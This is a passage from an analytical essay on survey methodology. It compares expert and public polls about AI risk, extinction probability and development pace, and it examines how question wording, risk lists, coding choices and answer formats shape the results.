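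In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose to stop and 47% chose to slow down, compared with 12% and 43% in the CBS poll. The "stop" option therefore accounts for 18 of the 22 points between the polls. Quinnipiac's added words could help explain this, because stopping until someone has checked for safety is a much smaller demand than stopping indefinitely. The condition also gives respondents a reason to choose stopping or slowing down, while neither poll mentions a reason to continue.

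The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of those words. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", whereas CBS asked about AI research and development in general. Someone could want companies to stop building more powerful models but continue research on medical AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also uses live interviewers who call landlines and cell phones, while CBS used YouGov, which surveys people online. People may give different answers to an interviewer than to a web page. Quinnipiac recorded 4% who didn't know or didn't answer, while the four published CBS shares account for nearly all respondents.

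Quinnipiac also asked about human survival, guardrails and safety standards, and any of these questions that came before the one on pace could have made respondents think about danger. Opinion may also have shifted in the week between the polls, since AI was in the news throughout September. Chance alone can't explain the gap, since the margins of error were 3.5 and 2.5 points.

Comparisons with the other polls make the safety condition a more plausible cause. AP-NORC polled on almost the same days as Quinnipiac and also uses a probability sample, recruited from randomly selected households (AP-NORC, *Survey Methodology*, 2026). Quinnipiac's figure for what companies should do was 13 points higher than AP-NORC's figure for "too fast". The two YouGov polls show the reverse. CBS's figure for what companies should do was 16 points lower than The Economist's figure for "too quickly", though this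 pair is less well matched because The Economist's figure covers registered voters while CBS surveyed all adults. If people were simply more reluctant to tell companies to slow down than to call AI too fast, Quinnipiac's figure should also have been lower than AP-NORC's. Something specific to Quinnipiac's survey probably raised it, and the safety condition is a good candidate.

These polls differ in the size of the majority and also in how many Americans wanted AI development to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) stated in its headline that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". That describes the CBS results well, but in Quinnipiac's poll almost a third of Americans wanted companies to stop, at least for a time.

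Polls that include an argument in each option produce different figures again. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. About a month later, 59% told Fox that AI was moving too quickly. The two results are compatible, since someone who thinks the current pace is about right can also favour care. Fox News warns in its methodology notes that "question wording and order can influence results".

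Another poll that year produced a figure lower than 55%. In April, 44% told the polling firm Public First that AI was developing too quickly, according to a Politico article that appeared in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026).

### The danger to humanity

Questions about extinction are the closest public counterpart to ESPAI's best-known item. Three of them have produced majorities that journalists quote widely.

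Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The 73% in its headline combines 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially threaten" cover even remote possibilities, so someone who thinks AI will almost certainly never kill anyone could still say they are concerned. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may take into account how likely they think the outcome is, while others may report only how bad it would be.

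Politico's poll, which Public First conducted on September 13–15, 2026, came closer to asking about probability. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that 15% thought the risk was small and 7% saw none. That leaves about 15% who gave no answer.

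In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents consider the destruction of humanity almost certain, 37% see at least a significant risk, 63% see at least a moderate one, and 78% see some risk. A journalist could accurately report any of these figures. The labels don't correspond to particular probabilities. A person who puts the chance at 5% might call it small because it probably won't happen, or significant because everyone would die if it did. The median ESPAI researcher could therefore be inside or outside the 63% who see at least a moderate risk.

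Yahoo and YouGov asked how likely various predictions about AI were to come true at some point in the future. One was "AI will destroy humanity", which 20% called very likely and 34% somewhat likely. The published total is 53% because of rounding. Unlike Quinnipiac's item, this one is about whether the outcome will happen, so it is closer to what ESPAI measures.

The 53% of Americans who called this likely may not all put the chance above one half, though. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% therefore called both predictions likely, although the two are hard to reconcile. Perhaps these people use "somewhat likely" to mean "quite possible", or perhaps they answered each line without thinking about the others. Between 53% and 64%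 called each of the five predictions likely, whether it was hopeful or frightening, which also suggests that many respondents tend to call whatever they read "somewhat likely".

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is about half the 53% in Yahoo's poll, which also asked about likelihood. The gap may be due to differences in the samples or the wording. "Go extinct" is more specific than "destroy humanity", which some people may take to mean ruining society. Falling public concern is an unlikely explanation, since other polls point to stable or rising concern.

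The Argument's poll also helps to explain how ESPAI's 5% can be consistent with the UCL survey, in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The Argument asked the same voters how likely AI extinction was and which two issues mattered most to them. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% of voters called extinction likely but did not name AI. So more than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI. For the public, at least, giving AI a low priority does not indicate that people consider extinction unlikely.

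Another poll that had people choose among risks gave a similarly low result for AI. In August 2025, YouGov asked which events were most likely to cause human extinction and let people choose up to three. In that poll, 16% chose robots or AI, and 55% chose nuclear war. This is consistent with the 53% in the Yahoo poll two months later, because a person can consider AI a likely cause and still think three others are more likely.

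Since 2023, YouGov has also repeatedly asked adults how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. In the first poll, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had stayed at about 45%. An old poll can therefore misrepresent some groups much more than others.

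Replacing "AI" with "a technology" in this item should raise the figure, because AI is only one of many technologies that might end humanity. But in March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found only 41% concerned about technology in general. The surveys are three years apart, so the wording may not explain the difference. Still, the result resembles the inconsistency in ESPAI's answers about loss of control, and naming a specific danger may make it more vivid for the public as well as for researchers.

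### How "concerned" becomes "believe"

Reports of these polls often describe a different construct from the one the poll measured. Roser quotes Quinnipiac's question in full and gives the figures for each level of concern, but then describes the 73% who were concerned as people who "believe there is a risk that AI could threaten the survival of humanity". Anyone who is concerned presumably does believe there is some risk. But some of the 25% who weren't concerned may believe it too, if they think the risk is small or prefer not to worry about it, so 73% is a minimum estimate of how many people believe there is a risk.

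International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) describes the same people as fearing the threat, although almost half of them had chosen "somewhat concerned", which is mild fear at most.

News coverage changed the meaning of the Politico result more. Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the roughly two-thirds of respondents who saw at least a moderate risk. Respondents had rated the size of a risk, not their emotions, and fewer than half would remain without the 26% who chose "moderate". Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* turned the Yahoo result into a firm prediction, although most of the respondents counted in that result had answered "somewhat likely".

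Errors can also go in the other direction. Jain's headline says voters think AI "could" end humanity, but these voters had called extinction likely. Its claim that they "don't care" is based on their not naming AI among their top two issues.

These changes make a worry, a judgement of risk and a prediction all look like the same belief. A reader who then compares them with ESPAI's 5% may conclude that most of the public expects extinction and researchers don't, which is a much stronger claim than the original answers support.

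### Introductions and loaded choices

Some questionnaires give respondents information before asking for an opinion. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) told respondents that AI enables computers to do things humans typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. This definition is fairly neutral, but it still draws attention to certain uses, and one that mentioned weapons or medical scans might draw it to others.

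Organisations that want to influence AI policy have more reason to word questions to get a particular result. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Because of that condition, someone who expects good safeguards can agree without expecting any harm, so the figure isn't comparable to an unconditional forecast like ESPAI's.

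The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls voters on AI regulation, includes background information in some of its questions. One item from AI Policy Institute (2026) begins with the statement that the federal government has been working with major AI companies on testing by government experts. Respondents who had never heard of this testing learn about it just before they give their views.

Another AIPI item combines two claims. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Neither agreeing nor disagreeing is accurate for a voter who considers the risk serious but distrusts Congress, or for one who considers it minor but wants Congress to address it. The 84% is therefore a poor measure of how many people think the risk is serious.

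AIPI deserves credit for publishing its wording and testing several versions of its questions. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight of them. The alternatives offered mattered even more. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's got 63% when the only other choice was no regulation, but 21% when the other choice was mandatory safety standards. Reporting that "63% of voters want a ban" would badly mislead readers about what voters prefer, even though it accurately reflects the first result.

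### "Don't know" and opt-in panels

Undecided people can make two polls look more different than they are. About 15% gave no answer on Politico's scale, compared with 2% in Quinnipiac's survey, whose interviewers read out the substantive options. Among people who answered, 74% saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll and 74% were concerned in Quinnipiac's. The match is partly luck, since "moderate risk" and "somewhat concerned" don't mean the same thing, but most of the 10-point difference between the full samples came from people who gave no answer.

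The Yahoo item shows no "not sure" answers, although 13% chose "not sure" on the preceding question, about AI's effect on humanity. If the same share had done so on the destruction of humanity, drawn from the other answers in proportion to their size, 46% would have called it likely instead of 53%, and the headline could not have reported a majority.

Results also depend on how a poll finds its respondents. Quinnipiac dials random numbers, but YouGov selects respondents from an opt-in panel and weights them to match the population. AIPI also uses opt-in panels. Roser left out opt-in polls and gives an example of why. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its probability panel, the figure was 3%.

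Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions most. If one in ten respondents clicked "yes" or "no" at random, a view that 3% of people hold would appear to have 7.7% support, while one that 53% hold would barely change. The 53% in the Yahoo poll is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than the Holocaust result. People who join online panels may also use AI more than others of the same age and education, and neither the usual weighting nor the published margin of error would account for that.

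### The extinction items beside ESPAI's

The table compares three public items with the general version of ESPAI's extinction question. The sign ≠ marks a clear difference from ESPAI, and ≈ marks a smaller one. The Yahoo item comes closest to measuring the same thing, but no public item matches ESPAI's answer format, and a better sample would not change that.

The top answer on Politico's scale, "almost certain", allows the most direct comparison because its meaning is clearer than that of "moderate", and 17% of the public chose it. On ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes, only about one in ten researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more. This suggests that firm pessimism is more common among the public. However, some poll respondents may have meant that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity, and ESPAI's format of dividing 100% among outcomes may make high answers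 less likely.

| Feature | ESPAI 2023, general version | Quinnipiac | Politico | Yahoo/YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Probability | ≠ Concern | ≈ Size of the risk | Likelihood |
| Cause | Future AI advances | ≈ Future AI systems | ≈ Advanced AI | ≈ AI |
| Outcome | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | ≠ Potential threat to human survival | ≈ Destruction of humanity | ≈ Destruction of humanity |
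| Time span | None | None | None | No deadline |
| Answer format | Percentage | ≠ Four levels of concern | ≠ Five levels, from no risk to almost certain | ≠ Four levels of likelihood |
| Respondents | 1,321 AI researchers | ≠ 1,202 US adults, by telephone | ≠ 2,064 US adults, online | ≠ 1,770 US adults, from YouGov's panel |
| Date | 2023 | ≠ September 2026 | ≠ September 2026 | ≠ October 2025 |
| Reported result | Median of 5% | ≠ 73% very or somewhat concerned | ≠ 63% see at least a moderate risk | ≠ 53% very or somewhat likely |

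## The lists of risks that surveys offer

Extinction is only one of the dangers that surveys ask about. Many questionnaires present a *category set*, a list of risks to rate or choose from, and the choice of list strongly affects which risk seems to worry people most. In the UCL survey, for example, the same researchers answered both a ready-made list and an open question. Cybercrime was among their top three choices on the ONS list, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 1.2% mentioned security and 0.9% fraud in the open question. The broader code "malicious use" (10.6%) probably includes some worries about cybercrime. The tasks also differed, since researchers could select several impacts on the list but had to name one main worry in the open question.

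Respondents can't choose a risk that isn't listed, and adding an "other" option does little to help because most people rate only the listed risks. In ESPAI 2023, only 115 of 1,345 researchers used that option, and 75% of those 115 thought the scenario they added deserved substantial or extreme concern (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

Respondents also choose a broad category more often than a narrow one. If a pollster replaces "misuse of AI" with fraud, cyberattacks, propaganda and weapons, people who would have chosen misuse will split among the four, and job loss might rank first even though no one has changed their mind.

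Splitting a category matters less when people rate every risk separately, because rating one risk highly doesn't stop them from rating another highly. But it also makes it easy to rate everything as worrying. In ESPAI, 86% of researchers gave the spread of false information one of the top two ratings, while 8.8% of UCL's researchers named misinformation as a main worry. The samples differ, but the tenfold difference comes mostly from asking one group to rate each risk and the other to name its main worries.

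### What each list contains

ESPAI's eleven scenarios cover the next thirty years, and researchers rated each on a four-level scale from "no concern" to "extreme concern". After false information came manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). The other six scenarios were:

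- bias that makes unjust situations worse
- a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals are not set right
- people spending less time with other people
- near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless
- AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the role of humans in decisions
- near-full automation that makes it hard to find meaning in life

The list leaves out privacy, environmental damage, the ordinary mistakes of AI systems, and job losses short of near-full automation. Some scenarios combine a cause with a result, so a researcher who fears an AI catastrophe but expects it to come from a technical fault rather than wrong goals has no obvious place to record that fear.

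Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) gives the wording of the list that Pew gave experts and the public in 2024. Respondents used a five-level scale to rate seven concerns: biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, people not understanding what AI can do, less connection between people, and job loss. A majority of the public was extremely or very concerned about each, from 55% for bias to 78% for impersonation.

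Pew's list of seven concerns leaves out weapons, concentration of power and loss of control. Pew separately asked how likely AI is to cause "major harm to humans" in the next 20 years, and 35% of the public called this extremely or very likely. But that question measures how likely people think such harm is rather than how concerned they are, so it can't show where the harm would have ranked among the seven.

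A later survey suggests that the list missed other concerns. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. The most common reason was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), followed by inaccurate information (18%) and people's ability to control AI (17%). The 2024 list included connections and inaccurate information, but not the erosion of abilities or people's control of AI. Job loss isn't among the four reasons Pew describes, although 56% of the public had rated it a high concern in 2024.

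The UCL team made its list of risks after collecting answers to an open question. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 codes. The team then refined the scheme and applied 51 codes to the full set, with up to three per answer. An open question lets people mention anything, but the coders decide how finely to divide what they say. For example, the UCL coders grouped worries about "black box" models with worries about explainability, but kept "misuse" apart from "malicious use".

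Decisions about how to code the answers affect the best-known result, the 3.4% for existential risk. Adding the separate codes for alignment and control and for disempowerment raises this to 8.4%. Adding advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%) brings the total to 12%, more than malicious use. The true share would be somewhat lower, because one answer can carry several codes. The shares for four codes about how people use AI add up to 26.8%, for example, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. With a similar overlap, about 11% of researchers would have named some danger from powerful or unsafe AI. Merging malicious use with misuse would put that category back on top, so neither ranking is more natural than the other.

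Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll had the shortest list. Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Of the respondents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% gave no opinion.

The Quinnipiac question asks people to choose between the danger from people misusing AI and the danger from AI itself. It leaves out harms that nobody intends, such as job loss or dependence on chatbots, and groups all misuse together, from fraud to biological weapons. The options also overlap, since a criminal who releases an autonomous agent fits both. A Quinnipiac dean concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI, but the question only measures how many people put each danger first, and someone extremely worried about both would still have to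 pick one.

Surveys of researchers show the same pattern, though. In ESPAI, the scenarios about dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers both ranked above the two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals. In UCL's survey, researchers named malicious use more often than existential risk and alignment combined. Experts and the public therefore seem to agree, across three quite different formats, that human misuse is the more pressing worry.

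### A common classification

Comparing the lists more fully requires a shared set of categories. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) provides one because "the same word may describe different problems". It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out the current classification, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains. A second classification groups risks by cause, based on whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

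The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risk categories in December 2025, and an earlier version of the repository had 23 subdomains rather than 24. Anyone who maps a survey onto the repository should therefore say which version they used.

The table places each ESPAI scenario and Pew concern under the subdomain whose definition fits it best, along with the main UCL codes and other questions asked of the public. The sign ≈ marks placements that a reader could reasonably dispute.

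| MIT subdomain | ESPAI scenarios | UCL codes | Pew's 2024 list | Other public questions | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | Bias | Bias | Bias | | Both |
| 1.2 Toxic content | | | | | Neither |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | | | | | Neither |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | | Privacy | Misuse of personal information | Data used without consent (ONS) | Both |
| 2.2 Security weaknesses | | Security | | | Experts |
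| 3.1 False or misleading information | | ≈ Misinformation | Inaccurate information | | Both |
| 3.2 Polluted information ecosystem | | Slop, indistinguishability | | ≈ Inaccurate information (Pew 2025) | Both |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | ≈ False information, opinion manipulation, authoritarian control | Manipulation | | Disinformation (ONS) | Both |
| 4.2 Fraud and targeted manipulation | | Fraud | Impersonation | Nefarious use (Pew 2025) | Both |
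| 4.3 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Dangerous groups | ≈ Malicious use | | Cybercrime (ONS), ≈ humans using AI to do harm (Quinnipiac) | Both |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Less human contact | Overuse, uncritical use | Less connection, ≈ not understanding AI | Less social interaction (ONS) | Both |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency | ≈ Loss of meaning | Human in the loop, deskilling, ≈ disempowerment | | ≈ Erosion of abilities and connections (Pew 2025) | Both |
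| 6.1 Concentrated power and unfair benefits | ≈ Inequality | Power concentration, tech companies | | | Experts |
| 6.2 Inequality and worse employment | ≈ Economic powerlessness | Jobs, inequality | Job loss | | Both |
| 6.3 Devalued human effort | | Creativity | | | Experts |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | | Geopolitics | | | Experts |
| 6.5 Governance failure | | ≈ Regulation | | | Experts |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | | Environment, energy and resources | | | Experts |
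| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Catastrophe from wrong goals, ≈ smaller human role in decisions | Alignment and control, ≈ existential risk | | Autonomous agents doing harm (Quinnipiac), ≈ control of AI (Pew 2025) | Both |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | | ≈ Advanced AI | | | Experts |
| 7.3 Unreliable AI | | ≈ Performance | | | Experts |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | | Black box, transparency | | | Experts |
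| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | | | | | Neither |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | | | | | Neither |

ESPAI's list covers eight of the 24 subdomains and Pew's covers six. Only discrimination, overreliance and employment are on both lists, so comparing the two rankings would mostly mean comparing different risks.

Eleven subdomains appear in surveys of both experts and the public, nine only in surveys of experts and four in neither. The nine are little evidence of what the public thinks, because eight of them come solely from UCL's open answers and no comparable study has sorted the public's answers into fifty codes. Pew did ask the public about AI's effect on the environment, but it asked whether the impact was positive or negative, not whether people were concerned about it.

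Some worries don't fit any category. Hype was the main worry of 5.1% of UCL's researchers, and 1.0% worried that AI progress might slow down. Worse customer service, which is on the ONS list, doesn't clearly fit either.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study that used the classification directly. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. Here, 272 experts rated 24 risks on probability, severity and overall concern. They expected some of the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. Neither is a separate item in ESPAI's list or Pew's, so neither could have ranked first in those surveys. Rating probability and severity separately also avoids the ambiguity of ESPAI's concern ratings.

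### Following misinformation through the lists

Misinformation looks like the easiest risk to compare, since nearly every survey mentions it. But the wording refers to at least three different problems.

ESPAI's scenario is that AI "makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes". This suggests people spreading falsehoods on purpose, which the MIT classification attributes to malicious actors. Pew's item is about "people getting inaccurate information from AI", which also covers a chatbot's unintentional errors. Deepfakes fit better under Pew's separate item on impersonation. ESPAI's 86% and the 70% of experts highly concerned in Pew's survey therefore measure different worries, and they also use different scales.

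UCL's "misinformation" code is closer to ESPAI's scenario than to Pew's item. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate it with a worry about fake news and videos influencing how people vote, and they put a chatbot's confident errors under "performance" (4.0%). In Pew's 2025 survey, the 18% who gave inaccurate information as their reason included people worried that it is getting harder to tell what is real, a concern closer to the pollution of the whole information ecosystem.

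Quinnipiac's question has no option for misinformation. Someone worried about election deepfakes would probably choose the option about humans using AI to do harm, while someone worried about chatbot errors would have to guess which option fits.

The two open questions allow a rough comparison between the groups. Pew asked its question only of the 57% of the public who rated the risks as high, so the 18% who mentioned misinformation are about 10% of all adults, close to the 8.8% of UCL's researchers. The questions and coding schemes differ, and people who rated the risks as medium might have mentioned misinformation too. Still, researchers and the public look far more alike here than a comparison of 86% with 10% would suggest.

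### Where coders could disagree

"Loss of control" is much harder to place in the MIT classification, which has no subdomain with that name and at least three that could apply: AI pursuing its own goals, loss of human agency, and governance failure. ESPAI's scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the human role in decisions fits the first two equally well. UCL describes "disempowerment" as a loss of agency or meaning due to automation, but its example answer is about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable and general.

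The choice matters most for public surveys. The 17% in Pew's survey who worried about control may not all fear runaway AI, because the answer Pew quotes as an example says that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about governance. If most of the 17% meant that, Quinnipiac's 33% would be the only figure in the table that clearly shows public concern about AI acting on its own. Asking first who causes the harm would help coders separate slow regulation, which is a human failure, from an AI with its own goals.

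"Job loss" is easier to classify, but the percentages for items in the same row may not be comparable. The MIT subdomain combines unemployment with inequality and poor-quality work, which UCL codes separately. ESPAI's scenario in the same row assumes that nearly all labor is automated. A researcher who expects AI to eliminate a fifth of jobs could be extremely concerned on Pew's item and not at all concerned on ESPAI's.

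### Testing the mapping

The usual test is to have two people code the same material independently and then measure how often they agree. Simple percentages flatter the coders, because two people who rarely use a category will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) shows how percent agreement and kappa can differ when two coders classify the risks that companies disclose in their annual filings. The coders agreed on 82% of decisions about competitive risks, but kappa was only 0.60, which implies that chance would have produced about 55% agreement. They agreed more often about reputational risks (95.5%) than about legal risks (90%), but kappa was lower for reputational risks (0.75 versus 0.80).

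Correcting for chance agreement is especially important for existential risk, which few people name. Suppose two coders each put 5 of 100 answers in this category, but only 2 of those answers are the same. They also agree on the 92 answers that neither put there, so their agreement is 94%. Chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa is 0.37.

O'Donovan and colleagues report no measure of agreement for their codes. Other work suggests that agreement would vary with the type of category. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 incidents in which AI affected children. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but fell below the conventional threshold of 0.80 on how the system had failed, and the paper treats findings that rely on the failure codes as provisional. Coders would probably agree less about loss of control, which describes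 how a system fails, than about job loss, which is a harm.

Language models can do this sorting with little human effort. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used one to place risks from different sources in common categories. The model classified each incident three times, and the catalog kept the categories that came up at least twice. This guards against random variation, but a model that misreads "control" may misread it the same way every time, so repeated runs can't replace an independent coder.

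A single kappa would be of little use for the closed lists, because ESPAI, Pew and Quinnipiac have only 20 items between them. Publishing each disagreement would be more informative. UCL's 3,718 open answers are better suited to the test, but a random tenth of them would include only about 13 that the team coded as existential risk. The second coder would need a larger share of the answers about existential risk, alignment and disempowerment, plus enough others to catch any that the first coder missed.

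## Experiments on wording and answer format

The September 2026 polls on the pace of AI differed in wording, sample and interview method, so comparing them can't show how much the wording mattered. A *split-ballot experiment* can measure this by randomly assigning respondents in the same survey to different versions of an item. Any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance is an instrument effect.

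### Two ways to ask "when"

ESPAI has included such an experiment since 2016. For every question about when AI will reach a milestone, Grace and colleagues gave a random half of respondents a *fixed-years* version and the other half a *fixed-probabilities* version. The fixed-years group estimated the chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

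Both versions ask how the probability of a milestone rises over time, so someone who sees a 50% chance within 20 years can say so in either. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. In 2023, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group.

These forecasts contradict each other. One group's answers imply that machines will probably outperform people at every task within twenty years of the survey, and the other group's imply that they probably won't. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect isn't a chance result from one sample.

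Nobody has established the cause, but the numbers in the question may act as hints. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may save the high probabilities for the last. A respondent asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% may assume that the milestone will come. People who doubted this had to write something like "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years.

Grace and colleagues report that 196 of the researchers they surveyed, about 7%, gave logically inconsistent answers, rating a milestone as less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. The team removed those answers.

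The published date of 2047 is best read as a compromise between 2040 and 2057. It gives equal weight to both versions because the team doesn't know which is more accurate. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same choice in forecasting research, where the two versions are called the probability format and the quantile format.

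The two versions produced forecasts 17 years apart, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. If AI Impacts had used one version in 2022 and the other in 2023, the new wording could have hidden the change in opinion or doubled it. Because it used both versions each time, the shift towards earlier dates is credible. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

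### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI's other large inconsistency involves two milestones that sound almost identical. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, while "full automation of labor" arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does better than a surgeon can, it is hard to see what would keep surgery from being automatable. The second milestone should therefore come at about the same time as the first, or earlier. Researchers put it decades later in all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare:

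| Round | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller at the early end. The 2023 forecasts gave a 10% chance of automating every task by 2027 and the same chance of automating every occupation by 2037, only ten years later. Most of the inconsistency is about how long automation could take if progress is slow.

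This experiment is less controlled than the first because the questions differed by more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

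That last request could explain much of the difference. "Every task" is abstract, so a respondent can answer from a general sense of how fast AI is moving. Respondents who have just pictured the hardest job to automate have a specific obstacle in mind, and one such job is enough to delay full automation. They named computer and mathematical work most often, with 91 answers, so many of them seem to have been thinking of jobs close to their own.

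Grace and colleagues add, from their experience of testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may answer about adoption despite being told not to. Asking a random half of respondents about specific occupations before the question on tasks would show how much the examples contribute.

These experiments suggest that people build an answer from whatever the question brings to mind rather than recalling a single stored forecast, and two logically equivalent questions can bring different things to mind. For this reason, AI Impacts warns against comparing its results with those of a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence.

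Some wording changes make little difference. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave almost the same answers about how much society should prioritise such research, differing by 0.03 standard deviations among 1,329 people. The question already gave four examples, and a fifth did little to change what "safety research" meant.

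### Very small probabilities

Percentages are awkward for very small chances. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million would have to enter 0.0001%, and many people would probably round to 0% or 1%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%. But the "1 in X" format can also confuse readers, who may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

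The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried both formats on the public as part of its 2022 tournament on existential risk. It recruited 912 college graduates online, who first answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

FRI then asked the same group again, this time giving ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. People answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the second estimate of AI risk was 600,000 times smaller than the first.

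The effect is very large, but the test doesn't show what caused it, because FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and everyone answered in percentages first. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to four groups: percentages with and without examples, and "1 in X" with and without examples.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discussed the results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In a follow-up, his team removed the smallest probabilities from the examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that they may have been badly miscalibrated, or that they just wanted to say the risk was very low. In the second case, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures what they believed, because each was only the nearest available way to say "tiny".

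Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to about 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 Karger gave as the answer. This is only one person's guess, but it shows why examples might improve estimates as well as distort them.

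Karger also recalls a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then answered about 15%. She apparently meant this to be reassuring, though many forecasters consider that number alarming.

The answer format could determine how far apart experts and the public appear to be. AI experts in the tournament, answering in percentages, gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. That is close to the public's 2% but 900,000 times the public's 1 in 30 million.

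### What people mean by 50% and "likely"

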